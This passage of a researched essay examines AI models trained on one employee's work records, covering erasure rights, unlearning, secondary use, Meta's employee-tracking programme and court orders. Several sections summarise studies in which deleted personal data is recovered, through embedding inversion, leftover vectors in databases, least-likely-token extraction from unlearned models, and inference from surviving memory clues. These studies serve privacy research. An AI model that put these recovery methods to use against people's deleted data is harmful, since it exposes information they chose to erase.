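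An exception for legal claims lets the company keep the claim files, including Lena's decisions, because a claimant may sue. That argument is much weaker for two years of screenshots, and it hardly justifies running a model that answers questions as Lena would.

Many organisations struggle with simpler requests. National regulators questioned 764 organisations about erasure, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) lists seven recurring problems in the results. Some organisations had no proper internal procedure, and some used weak anonymisation instead of deleting the data. *Delete and Disclose*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, adds that many others had good practices, such as a dedicated team for these requests. If Lena's employer used weak anonymisation, it would replace her name with "Assessor 14" and keep the rest, although people in the regional trade could still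 recognise her.

### Finding everything

By month 24, Lena's data has spread well beyond the original recordings. The system has turned many records into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content and let software find passages with similar meanings. Suppose the company has also used notes from Lena and 39 colleagues to tune a general claims assistant.

| Where Lena's data sits | What deletion takes | Who can check |
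|---|---|---|
| Raw recordings | Deleting the files and any exported copies | The company, from its storage logs |
| Captions, summaries and inferences | Finding everything the system wrote from the recordings | The company, if it logged what each item came from |
| Embeddings | Rebuilding the index without them, or destroying their encryption key | Someone who can read the disk |
| Retrieval memory | Deleting the entries and whatever the system derived from them | Someone who can search the whole store, not only ask the assistant |
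| Weights tuned on Lena alone | Deleting the file | The company, though outsiders can't rule out a copy |
| Weights tuned on 40 people | Retraining without her data | An auditor with the weights and the training records |
| Backups | Waiting for them to expire, or destroying their keys | The company, by restoring one |
| Copies held by others | Asking every holder to delete | Only the holder |

The captions and summaries complicate deletion because software wrote them, often by combining many records. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) give the example of a woman who tells her assistant a new door code. The assistant writes a summary of the day, then a separate fact, and a week later a profile entry based on the summary. If she deletes her message, the code survives in all three. In one of their tests, a small language model writing the memory copied 14 of 35 planted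 secrets exactly into later entries. They also found that when a user deletes a memory from mem0, an open-source memory tool, it writes the old text into a history table. According to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a chatbot's own later replies can also preserve deleted information.

Ameur and colleagues encrypt every item with a key that depends on the keys of everything the system read when writing it. If the company destroys the key to one of Lena's notes, every summary and inference that drew on the note becomes unreadable, including copies in backups, without anyone having to find them. In a test, an attacker with all the files and the current keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each item had its own independent key, and none when the keys were linked.

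The method also destroys a lot of information from messages that were not deleted. If the company deletes a random share *p* of the source messages, a summary written from *f* messages survives with a probability of about (1 − *p*)^*f*. Deleting 1% of messages leaves 96% of summaries intact if each draws on four messages (0.99⁴), but only 27% if each draws on 130 (0.99¹³⁰). Ameur and colleagues measured similar losses when they deleted 1% of messages, which erased 3.8% of memories written from four-message windows and 73.0% of those written from whole sessions.

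This loss doesn't matter if Lena wants everything deleted. It would matter if she stayed and wanted to remove only her notes from the three weeks of depression, since later summaries may have drawn on them. The company could have the system rewrite the lost summaries from the remaining records. Linked keys would not erase anything that Lena had repeated elsewhere, that someone had already copied out, or that a model had learned in its weights.

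### Embeddings and memories that outlast deletion

A company might keep embeddings after deleting the text, assuming that nobody can read a list of numbers. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained a program to turn embeddings back into text. The program rebuilt 47.4% of short health-related questions and 24.5% of general instructions word for word from embeddings made by one of OpenAI's models. The health questions often followed stock phrasings, which may have made them easier to rebuild. All the texts were 60 to 80 characters long, so the result applies better to a one-line inference, such as "knows current prices of fertility drugs", than to a page of notes.

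Deleting an embedding often leaves it on the disk. Vector databases, which store and search embeddings, commonly mark an entry as deleted and skip it in searches rather than remove it, which would slow the system down. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, tested three such systems. They read the deleted entries back from two of them, but their tools could not open the third's storage format. From the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies of living people, they recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. Reconstruction failed almost completely on real intensive-care notes. The attack worked as well on an old backup as on the live system.

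They recommend encrypting the embeddings, destroying the key on deletion, and keeping a digitally signed record of the event. Lena could ask for that record, one of the few pieces of evidence available to someone outside the company. It would show that the software logged the deletion of a key, but it could not rule out that someone had copied the key or the text beforehand.

Even after an entry is deleted from a retrieval memory, the remaining entries can together reveal it. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long simulated conversations, each with a series of ordinary remarks that hinted at it. They then deleted the messages that stated the secrets, along with everything derived from those messages. In the simplest of the five memory systems, the assistant then answered questions about 57% to 60% of the secrets, down from over 90%. But when the researchers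 gave the same language model the surviving clues directly, it worked out 85% to 99% of the secrets across the five systems. It still worked out 39% to 76% after they deleted ten more messages chosen by a language model.

Zhang and colleagues designed every secret to leave several separate trails, so ordinary facts may be easier to remove. But the experiment shows why asking the assistant is a poor way to check whether a fact is gone. If Lena deleted only the note about the fridge full of hormone injections, her calendar and the visit to the parental leave page would remain. The assistant might stop mentioning fertility treatment only because its search no longer brought those records together.

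Files outside the company's own systems are the hardest to trace. The software vendor has copies, managers may have downloaded summaries, and trainees may have saved exercises that the model wrote in Lena's style. When the company erases her data, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Deleting data can take several steps even in a consumer product with one provider. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with lasting memory, notes that ChatGPT users have to delete saved memories, chat history, files and data in connected apps separately.

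### Removing one person from a shared model

The weights tuned on Lena alone are technically among the easiest things to delete, because nobody else's data depends on them and the company can throw the file away. Deleting the general claims assistant would also discard what it learned from the other 39 assessors, which the company would like to keep. Machine unlearning methods are meant to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model.

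Exact methods retrain the model without the withdrawn data. One example is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021. The developer divides the data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers, for instance by a vote. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each addition. When someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the model for that person's shard, starting from the copy saved before their data was added.

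Suppose training on all 40 assessors costs €10,000, and cost rises in proportion to the amount of data. With ten shards of four assessors each, retraining Lena's shard costs at most €1,000. If her notes were the last slice in the shard, the company can go back to the copy it saved just before adding them and pay almost nothing. But if it had scattered her notes across all ten shards, it would have to retrain all ten and pay close to €10,000 again. So the saving depends on how the company arranged the data long before she withdrew. The method also has ongoing drawbacks, because each of the ten models learns from only four assessors and all ten have to run for every answer.

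Approximate methods adjust the finished model. A common form of unlearning reverses ordinary training for the data to be forgotten, making the right answer less likely, while a second term in the calculation is meant to preserve everything else. This takes much less computation than retraining a large model, but it can hide the information without removing it.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained models on the invented personal details of 400 people, then used five approximate unlearning methods to make the models forget some of those details. After one method, the model answered questions about the forgotten postcodes with nonsense and scored 100% for forgetting. The researchers then picked the letter or digit the model rated least likely at every step, and recovered nearly 97% of the postcode information.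 The unlearning had made the correct characters the least likely ones, so anyone who knew this could recover them.

The postcode test covered only five people, and it required access to the model's internals, which Lena's employer and its vendor have but a claimant using a chat window would not. Another method taught the model to refuse, and seemed to remove 82% of the information about birth years. When the researchers allowed only plausible years as answers, the measured removal fell to 3%. One of the five methods held up considerably better, though a wider search still recovered more than random guessing did.

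Ordinary maintenance can also bring forgotten material back. Companies often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) examined four methods that had cut a model's accuracy on the forgotten material to between 1% and 4%. After compression to four bits, accuracy was between 5% and 26%. This happened when the fine-tuning was stored in a small add-on to a compressed model, but not when the developer merged the two before compressing. Khan and Sohel designed a method that survived compression, but it left the model with under 5% accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep, compared with roughly 50% for the other methods.

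Compression does not always undo unlearning. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept word-for-word recall low after four-bit compression, at 5.8 out of 100 for news articles (up from 1.1) and 0.9 for books. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless new data can also bring back what it had forgotten, and an insurer would probably keep tuning its assistant on new claims. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks that exploit unlearning itself by comparing the model from before the deletion with the one after it, so an old copy on somebody's laptop could help reveal what Lena wanted removed.

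The best test of an approximate method is to compare its result with a model that never saw the data. Hu and colleagues made this comparison, and their recovery trick gained essentially nothing from the retrained model. A company that uses an approximate method presumably can't afford to retrain for every request, but it could at least run the comparison once on a smaller model first. Even then, Lena would have to trust the company, because a provider can secretly keep the data and still pass a verification check, as *Always-On Agents* points out.

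### Does the law reach the weights?

If a model contains personal data, storing the model counts as processing, so after Lena withdraws consent the company needs a legal ground even to keep it. The EDPB (2024) concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and told regulators to judge each case separately. In slides on the opinion, the EDPB (2025) explains that a model can be anonymous if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the training data from it directly or obtain them by asking it questions.

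The model of Lena clearly fails this test, because its purpose is to provide information about her. The opinion gives a similar example, a model tuned on one person's voice recordings to imitate that voice. The general claims assistant is less clear-cut. The company can keep it if it is very unlikely to reveal anything about Lena. But Hu and colleagues' results suggest that questioning the assistant is not enough to establish this, since a model can answer with nonsense while its probabilities still reveal the postcode.

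The EDPB also considered models whose developers broke the law during training. According to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, another law firm's summary, regulators could then fine the developer, make it erase some or all of the dataset, or order retraining. The opinion also mentions deleting the model. These measures would help Lena if her consent had never been valid, for instance because she could not freely refuse her employer. If it was valid, the training was lawful and she has to rely on the right to erasure.

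In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has ordered several companies to delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, over allegations that the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, the facial data of users who had not expressly agreed, and any facial recognition models it had developed from users' pictures. It also had to confirm in a sworn statement that it had deleted the models. The Commission imposed similar terms on WW International in 2022 over children's data from a weight-loss app, on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 over facial recognition in its shops, and on the software company Avast in 2024 over browsing records.

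These orders remove the commercial benefit of misusing data, which a fine alone may not do. But they apply to deception or other unlawful conduct by a company, and they don't let a person recall a model after changing their mind. A sworn statement is also only the company's own account, although lying in one has serious consequences.

### Retiring a model

A model may need to be switched off even when nobody has withdrawn consent. Bonagiri and colleagues distinguish revocation, which lets a person pause, narrow or deactivate a cognitive digital twin, from retirement, which takes the twin out of service because it is outdated, unsafe, unwanted or no longer valid for its purpose. They argue that people should be able to object that a model is stale without proving a technical fault.

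Suppose Lena had stayed and was happy for the company to keep using the model. By year four her judgement has shifted and the company has rewritten its policies, but the model still decides as she did in year two. Her consent doesn't make its answers right, and the people most affected are claimants and trainees. Every six months, the company could test again whether the model predicts her decisions better than her colleagues' usual decision does, using new hard claims that she decides without seeing the model's answers. If it didn't, the company would have no reason to keep calling it a model of Lena.

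After Lena leaves, nobody can check whether the model still decides as she would, because she is no longer there to decide. A model of a former employee should therefore have an end date, even if she gladly lets the company keep it for a while. The company need not delete the model immediately when it stops using it. If the model has sent letters in her name, the company may need a locked copy to answer a claimant's complaint, and that copy should have a deletion date too.

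The company may also resist her request by arguing that the judgement in the model is its own know-how, since it paid for the two years, supplied the claims and trained her. The argument has some force. Colleagues who learned from Lena won't forget her advice when she leaves, and nobody thinks they should. A firm that couldn't keep what it learned from its staff would lose that knowledge whenever someone resigned.

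But the firm can keep the lessons without keeping a model of the person. It can make it policy that assessors ask for photographs when a repair estimate looks high, and that policy need not refer to Lena. It cannot separate the answer to "what would Lena decide?" from her in this way, because the answer's value comes from being about her. EU trade secrets law leaves employees free to use the experience and skills they honestly acquired at work, which suggests that a skill does not become company property just because someone learned it on the job. However, that rule protects Lena's freedom to work for a competitor and does not settle whether her old employer may keep a model that imitates her.

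Bonagiri and colleagues think the person should have enforceable rights over how a twin is used, including correction and deletion, and that neither the person nor the provider should own it outright. This fits data protection law, under which Lena's rights don't depend on who owns the files. A company that wants to keep what she knows would do better to pay her to write a manual before she leaves.

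### When the person has died

If Lena had died in month 20, she could no longer have withdrawn her consent. The GDPR does not protect the personal data of the dead, though member states can make their own rules. France, for example, lets people leave instructions about what happens to their data after they die. Claimants and other living people in her records would keep their rights over information about themselves. Her family would have no general right under the GDPR to have the model switched off.

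Most writing on models of the dead concerns chatbots for grieving families. In *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, Spitale and Germani (2025) argue that such a model should exist only if the person, while alive, made an explicit, informed decision to allow it, as with a will. In their view, heirs or the estate should then control the model and be able to revise, pause or permanently retire it, while the company only looks after it for them. Spitale and Germani also want the model to preserve what the person left, without inventing memories or developing further.

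Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, think that consent given before death has limits. One of their cases is Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer and worked with the company Eternos on an interactive version of himself. He recorded 300 phrases so that software could copy his voice, and answered questions about his life. According to a German report, the result would belong to his wife, who could decide whether to delete it and was unsure whether she would use it. The system also relied on outside language models, which could change after his death and give answers he had never heard. Bommer consented about as clearly as anyone can, but his consent does not show whether he would have accepted those answers.

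They therefore want relatives, and people whose messages or photographs went into the model, to be able to ask for notice, a review or the removal of their own material, but not to have a veto. Somebody has to judge these disputes, though, and their proposal gives much of that work to the provider, which may earn money for as long as the model runs. Spitale and Germani's rule is simpler because the heirs decide, but it offers little to a sister or former partner who is not an heir and whose private messages are in the archive.

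Shi and DiFranzo examined the public pages of 93 products, including 53 memorials or simulations of dead people. For 45 of those 53, information about deleting or exporting material was missing or vague. One researcher did most of the coding, and some providers may have better controls than their public pages describe, but a relative without an account would have only those pages to rely on.

The two proposals agree more about refusal than about permission. If someone refused while alive, neither proposal justifies a relative or a company building the model anyway. Consent is harder to interpret as years pass and the software changes. It seems sensible to require more agreement for changing a model than for switching it off, because a family can keep the original recordings after the model is switched off.

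Spitale and Germani would also limit these models to purposes such as remembrance and rule out commercial exploitation. An insurer that kept using a model of a dead assessor for advice on burst pipes would breach those limits even if she had agreed to it. Lena could spare her family the decision by adding a line to the form in month 0 that requires the company to stop using the model when her employment ends or when she dies, whichever comes first.

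## What else can the data and the model be used for?

That line in the form would stop the company from using Lena's model after she leaves, but it would not prevent secondary uses, meaning uses other than the one she agreed to, while she still works there. She agreed to a model that answers questions about insurance claims. Two years of her messages, notes and screenshots could also help someone guess whether she is ill, how small a pay rise she would accept, or whether she is about to resign.

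### How a new use begins

Often nobody intends to misuse the data or the model. Lena's manager moves on, and his successor inherits the system. He has never seen the form she signed, so when he plans the salary round he types in a question about her. Or a larger insurer buys the company, acquires the archive, and wants to use it for other purposes.

Old recordings also gain uses as software improves. The phone screenshots used for LongNAP date from spring 2021, when describing them all in words would have taken a huge number of human readers. Software can now do that work, so the effort required no longer protects such an archive. The people recorded had joined a research project, and nothing suggests that anyone wronged them.

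Some new uses come from outside the organisation. A court can order a company to keep records or hand them over, and anyone who finds a leaked archive can use it as they like. In 2025 the security news site Cybernews reported that WorkComposer, an app that employers use to monitor staff, had left more than 21 million screenshots in cloud storage that anyone could open. Employers had taken the screenshots to check that people were working, but a thief could have searched them for passwords.

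Lena's company can promise that managers won't ask the model about her health, and it can keep that promise, but a judge may still want her notes.

### Purpose limitation and the compatibility test

European law restricts secondary use through the principle of purpose limitation. Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. The principle leaves some room for change. The Article 29 Working Party (2013), the group of European regulators that preceded the EDPB, acknowledged that existing data may be useful for purposes not specified at the start, and described the principle as a balance between predictability and flexibility.

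According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2019), an organisation can use data for a new purpose if the person consents, if a European or national law provides for it, or if the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for judging compatibility.

Suppose Lena's employer wants to use her notes to rewrite its claims handbook. It also sells income protection insurance, which pays part of a person's salary if they become too ill to work, and Lena has applied for a policy. The employer wants to use the model and its stored inferences to help set the price of her policy.

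| Factor in Article 6(4) | Rewriting the claims handbook | Pricing Lena's own policy |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old purpose and the new one | Close, since both concern deciding claims well | None, except that the same company does both |
| Context of the collection | She wrote the notes so that colleagues could learn from them | She wrote them as an employee and would not expect them to affect her as a customer |
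| Nature of the data | Mostly reasoning about claims, though some notes mention claimants' illnesses | Includes inferences about her own health, which the GDPR specially protects |
| Possible consequences for her | Small | A higher premium or a refusal |
| Safeguards | An editor can remove names and personal details | The company can't remove her identity, because the price is for her |

The handbook would probably pass if the editor is careful about the claimants. The insurance price does badly on every factor. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, explains that the test gets stricter as the consequences for the person get more serious, and that encryption, access restrictions and replacing names with codes can count in the organisation's favour. Dastra, which sells privacy software, gives an example similar to the insurance case. A company that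 collected people's details to find job candidates could not treat a sales campaign aimed at the same people as compatible with the original purpose.

Many real proposals would fall between these two. If the company used the model to check Lena's recent decisions for mistakes, it could argue that this is closely linked to the original purpose, since both concern the quality of her decisions. But the check might lead to a disciplinary hearing, and the GDPR does not say how much weight to give each factor. I think the consequences should outweigh the link, because Lena shared her doubts candidly to help colleagues and would have written more guardedly for an auditor.

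The company may not be able to use the compatibility test at all. In guidance on connected cars, the EDPB said an organisation that needed consent to collect data can't use the test to avoid asking for consent again. The Article 29 Working Party also thought specific opt-in consent would "almost always be necessary" for large-scale data analysis that directly affects individuals, according to a law firm's summary that ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, circulated to one of its mailing lists.

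The test's weak point is that the company applies it to itself, usually in private. The company has to tell Lena before it uses her notes for a new purpose, but if it decides that the purpose isn't new, it tells her nothing. She would then have no reason to connect a high insurance quote with her notes.

Purpose limitation also works less well for shared models than for data. If the general claims assistant turned out to contain no personal data, the company could sell it for any purpose. Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier have proposed extending the principle to trained models, so that a developer would have to state a model's purpose and keep to it.

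### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

The best-documented recent case of secondary use at work is at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In April 2026 the company told its American staff that it was installing software called the Model Capability Initiative on their work computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional screenshots. According to internal memos quoted in Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), Meta's AI models struggled with simple tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and employees could help the models improve "simply by doing their daily work".

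A separate memo from Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them. Meta was planning to lay off a tenth of its workforce starting on 20 May, so staff could easily conclude that they were training their replacements.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when employees asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that they could not do so on a work laptop.

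MCI collected data broadly despite its narrow stated purpose. In late May, Reuters journalists Paul and Sterling reported that it was drawing data from more than 200 apps and websites. It also captured emails and direct messages that people outside the United States sent to American colleagues. Some employees complained that it had used up a month's home internet allowance within days.

One employee had analysed MCI's log files with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and others repeated the analysis. She found that Meta had attached MCI to its existing security software, which gave MCI access to code changes, web addresses, whatever people copied and pasted, and the times when their computers slept and woke, and that MCI stored all this unencrypted. She thought the data would support "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". A Meta spokesperson called the conclusions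 "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to address her specific claims, and the post later disappeared.

Her account of what the data made possible and Meta's promise about how it would use the data could both be true. Recordings detailed enough to teach an agent to fill in a spreadsheet also show how each employee fills one in, so only the company's restraint kept it from using them to examine individual employees.

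Kleanthi Sardeli of the European privacy group noyb told Paul and Sterling that employees' chats exist for work communication and that feeding them to an AI model is incompatible with that purpose. Meta told the Irish regulator that European employees' data did not fall within the tool's "primary purpose", but this does not settle what happens to the data once the tool has captured them. Meta had also told staff that it separated MCI data from identifying information, and so could not look up or delete one person's records. But a private message can identify its writer without a name attached, so the separation may have taken away people's right to deletion while leaving them identifiable.

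Employees organised a petition, which had gathered more than 1,500 signatures by early June. They worried about passwords, immigration documents and card details, and warned about leaks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the programme at a staff meeting. In leaked audio quoted in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, he said AI models learn from watching "really smart people do things" and that Meta's employees were on average more intelligent than the contractors it could hire for the job.

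In June Meta made some concessions. According to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*, employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time to do something sensitive. They could also ask for a full exemption, though the memo did not explain who would get one. Shopifreaks (2026), a newsletter summarising a report in The Information, adds that Meta planned to record summaries of activity instead of exact keystrokes and to let only a "handful" of engineers see the raw data.

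Later that month it emerged that far more people than that could see it. *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stephane Kasriel, a Meta vice president, told staff the company had discovered the problem on 18 June and dealt with it within four hours, but the fix did not hold. On 22 June an engineer issued a security notice about employee data in 45,000 database tables, which anyone inside the company could open. According to WIRED, the notice listed "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people and performance data". A fault in access permissions caused the exposure, and no outside attacker was involved.

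Meta suspended MCI the same day, but Reuters reported that the software was still recording that afternoon because the pause took time to reach every machine. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Futurism notes that Bosworth had promised the data would be "tightly controlled". He admitted that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review. One employee wrote that thousands of staff had opened personal tax and medical information on their work computers.

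By mid-September the programme was still suspended and the petition had passed 1,800 signatures, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta said taking part would be optional if MCI returned. It had not explained how it had used the data or whether it had trained any model on them.

No public evidence shows that Meta broke its promise about other uses, but the exposure meant that a manager could have read a subordinate's private conversations without anyone at Meta approving that use. The protests led Meta to add a pause button, but the programme stopped only after the leak.

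### Copies of colleagues

Meta pooled its recordings to teach models office work in general, while other people use AI to copy particular colleagues. In spring 2026 a free program called Colleague Skill spread among Chinese technology workers. A user gives it a co-worker's messages and documents from workplace apps, and it writes instructions that an AI agent follows to imitate how that person works and talks. Its maker intended it partly as a stunt about layoffs, but it works on real messages.

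Copying someone using only the messages in an inbox is more troubling than asking workers to write down their expertise, as companies in the Caixin report did, because those workers at least knew about it and could choose their words. If one of Lena's trainees built a copy from three years of her replies, her consent form with the company would not apply. As in the Personal Imitation Game, the copy might reproduce her manner better than her knowledge, and a trainee could easily mistake its convincing tone for her judgement.

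### Advertisers, buyers and brokers

People tell chatbots things they would not put in a search box, and often explain why, and advertisers would pay for that information. In October 2025 Meta announced that, from 16 December, it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and adverts they see. Someone who chats about hiking might see adverts for boots. Meta excluded conversations about sensitive subjects such as religion, health and political views from advert selection, and did not at first introduce the change in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Elsewhere, users could avoid it only by not using the assistant.

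OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. The system matches adverts to the subject of the conversation, and OpenAI says it does not show conversations to advertisers or sell them users' data. This safeguard is real but imperfect. If an advert for debt advice appears only in conversations about debt, the advertiser learns that everyone who clicks on it was discussing debt.

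A bankrupt company may have little to sell except its customers' data. 23andMe, which analysed customers' DNA from saliva samples, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with the genetic data of about 15 million people. Its privacy statement had warned that customers' information might be sold in a bankruptcy. The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with an offer of $256 million. More than two dozen states went to court, arguing that 23andMe could not sell the data without customers' express consent. The eventual buyer was a non-profit organisation led by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder, which paid $305 million and promised to honour the existing privacy policy.

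The outcome was milder than many customers had feared. Around 1.9 million of them had asked for deletion by June, but customers could only leave or wait to see who won. Their relatives, whose DNA is partly in the same files, could do neither. If Lena's employer went bankrupt, a model that reproduced the judgement of its best assessor might be among the few assets a competitor wanted. Under the GDPR, a buyer in Europe would still have to respect the original purposes, which it would have to find on a form in the defunct company's files.

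Data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people, can receive workers' records through the ordinary software of a small business. In 2021 Intuit told about 1.4 million businesses that used its online payroll products that it would share their payroll data with Equifax, a large American credit agency, unless they opted out within weeks. Equifax runs a service that confirms people's jobs and pay to lenders and others, which can help some employees get loans faster. But Intuit offered the choice to employers rather than to the employees whose records it would share.

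Insurers have bought data of this kind. General Motors recorded hard braking and speeding through a feature it promoted as a way for drivers to improve their habits. It passed the data to brokers, who supplied it to insurers, and some drivers found out only when their premiums rose. After the Federal Trade Commission took action, GM agreed in January 2025 to a five-year ban on giving such data to consumer reporting agencies. Lena would be in a similar position if an insurer priced her policy using the candid notes she wrote to help her colleagues.

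### Court orders, warrants and privilege

In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including ones that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over copyright and wanted to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. The order exempted some business customers. The judge turned down individual users who asked to join the case to defend their privacy. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended that September.

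The court then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. Those users had done nothing relevant to the dispute. Removing their names protects them less than it once would have, because language models are now good at matching anonymous text to people, but the court's restrictions on who may see the sample also give them some protection.

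Police requests usually concern a particular person. In October 2025 Forbes reported on what appeared to be the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI to identify a user from their prompts. Investigators were looking for the administrator of a child abuse site, who had mentioned some harmless ChatGPT prompts to an undercover agent. The same month, federal prosecutors charged a man with starting the fire that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. Their evidence included his ChatGPT history, in which he asked whether someone is at fault if their cigarette starts a fire. Few people would object to warrants in cases like these, but investigators could use them only because the company had kept the conversations. A model that stores inferences would hold guesses about the suspect as well as his own words.

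Some conversations, such as confidential ones with a lawyer, are privileged, which means that a court can't normally force anyone to disclose them. Two American rulings from February 2026 reached different results about conversations with a chatbot. In *United States v. Heppner*, a businessman accused of fraud had used Claude to prepare reports about his legal position and later sent them to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff let prosecutors use the reports. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that its provider's privacy policy allowed disclosure to the authorities, so Heppner could not expect confidentiality. Heppner had also acted without his lawyers' instructions, and the judge suggested that the result might have been different if they had directed him to use Claude.

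In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a plaintiff without a lawyer hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. She was preparing her own case, and the law protects such preparation from the opposing side. Giving the material to a program was not the same as giving it to an opponent. The two rulings can be reconciled, since they depended largely on who was preparing the legal case. A federal court in California had reasoned similarly in 2025, when it protected prompts that music publishers had used to investigate Claude for a lawsuit, except those they had relied on in court.

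None of this would help Lena much. Her daily notes are not legal preparation, and she has no special relationship of confidence with the software. If a claimant sued over a refused fire claim, his lawyers could ask for the note in which she wrote that he was probably exaggerating. They might also want to question her model about the claim. A court should be wary of treating the model's answer as evidence of what Lena thought, because it would be a prediction made after the event. If she fell out with her employer, the company wouldn't need a court order to read what she had written about her work, because it already holds the archive. For the same reason, she would be unwise to draft a complaint about her manager on the recorded computer.

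### A model used for a job nobody tested it on

A model can also be inaccurate when it is reused for a new purpose. Suppose the company extends the recording to all 1,000 of its staff, and the personnel department uses each person's model to predict whether they will resign within a year. Fifty people will leave. The models correctly flag 35 of them (70%) and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 who will stay (10%).

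| | Will leave | Will stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 130 flagged people, 35 (27%) are leavers and the other 95 had no plans to go. Stayers outnumber leavers by 19 to one, so a small error rate among stayers produces more names than a high success rate among leavers. The system is right about 890 of 1,000 people, or 89%, while a program that predicted nobody would resign would be right about 95%.

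People on the list are more than five times as likely to leave as the average employee, so a manager who asked all 130 of them about their workload would reach most of the future leavers and do the others no harm. If he used the list to decide whom to train for promotion, he would pass over 95 loyal people, and some of them would probably start looking for another job. If they resigned, the system would seem more accurate than it was.

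The share of flagged people who are leavers also depends on staff turnover where the company uses the model. At a call centre where 200 of 1,000 people leave each year, the same success and error rates would produce 140 correct flags and 80 wrong ones, so 64% of those flagged would be leavers. A vendor could quote that figure honestly and still mislead an insurer with low staff turnover.

Even these numbers are generous, since they assume that somebody has measured how well the models predict resignations. The company tested Lena's model on insurance claims, so its score of 0.93 doesn't measure how well it predicts whether she would leave. The software doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of answer, and a manager who has seen the score would probably trust both equally.

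### When reuse is worth having

A rule against all secondary use would be a mistake. Biobanks depend on secondary use, because without stored records, researchers studying a disease that takes 20 years to develop would have to wait 20 years. In psychiatry, researchers with a better way to detect a coming relapse could test it on old phone data from patients whose outcomes are known, which would be faster than monitoring new patients and would spare them the monitoring.

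Reusing data also means recording fewer bystanders. Every new month of screenshots captures more friends and coworkers, but Shaikh and colleagues could train LongNAP without recording anyone again. Sometimes reuse is also best for the people in the records. An audit of the notes and decisions of Lena and the other assessors might show that the company distrusts claimants from certain neighbourhoods. Her consent form did not cover such an audit, but the claimants would have good reason to want it.

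The GDPR treats reusing data for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest as compatible with the original purpose, so a researcher doesn't have to pass the compatibility test, as Dastra explains. The exception requires safeguards, such as using no more data than the study needs and replacing names with codes where possible.

Medical reuse is acceptable mostly because no clinic or employer treats any one participant differently as a result. The same condition would allow the neighbourhood audit, if the auditors reported patterns across the company and did not pass Lena's private doubts to her manager. It would rule out the resignation list, which is meant to single people out. If a use does affect the person, as when a clinic checks old phone data to adjust a patient's treatment, the clinic should first ask for the patient's consent again and test the model on that task.

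People also need to know who will receive their data, because "research" can cover recipients they would never have chosen. In 2023 The Observer reported that UK Biobank had shared data with companies in the insurance sector several times since 2020, although an early public statement had said insurers would not have access. UK Biobank defended the sharing as approved health research that used data without names and fell within participants' consent. That may be a correct reading of the consent form, but volunteers who remembered the early statement could reasonably feel misled. A public list of every recipient and purpose, sent to participants each year, would have given them a chance to object before the data went out.

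## Does continuous recording change how people think and act?

People who cannot know where their records will end up can protect themselves by being careful about what goes into them.

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back from lawful speech, enquiry or conduct because somebody is or may be watching. Reactivity is broader and covers any change in behaviour that measurement causes, including changes for the better. Both matter to Lena and to her employer, whose model learns from her while she knows she is being recorded.

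### Fear of a penalty or the pull of the group

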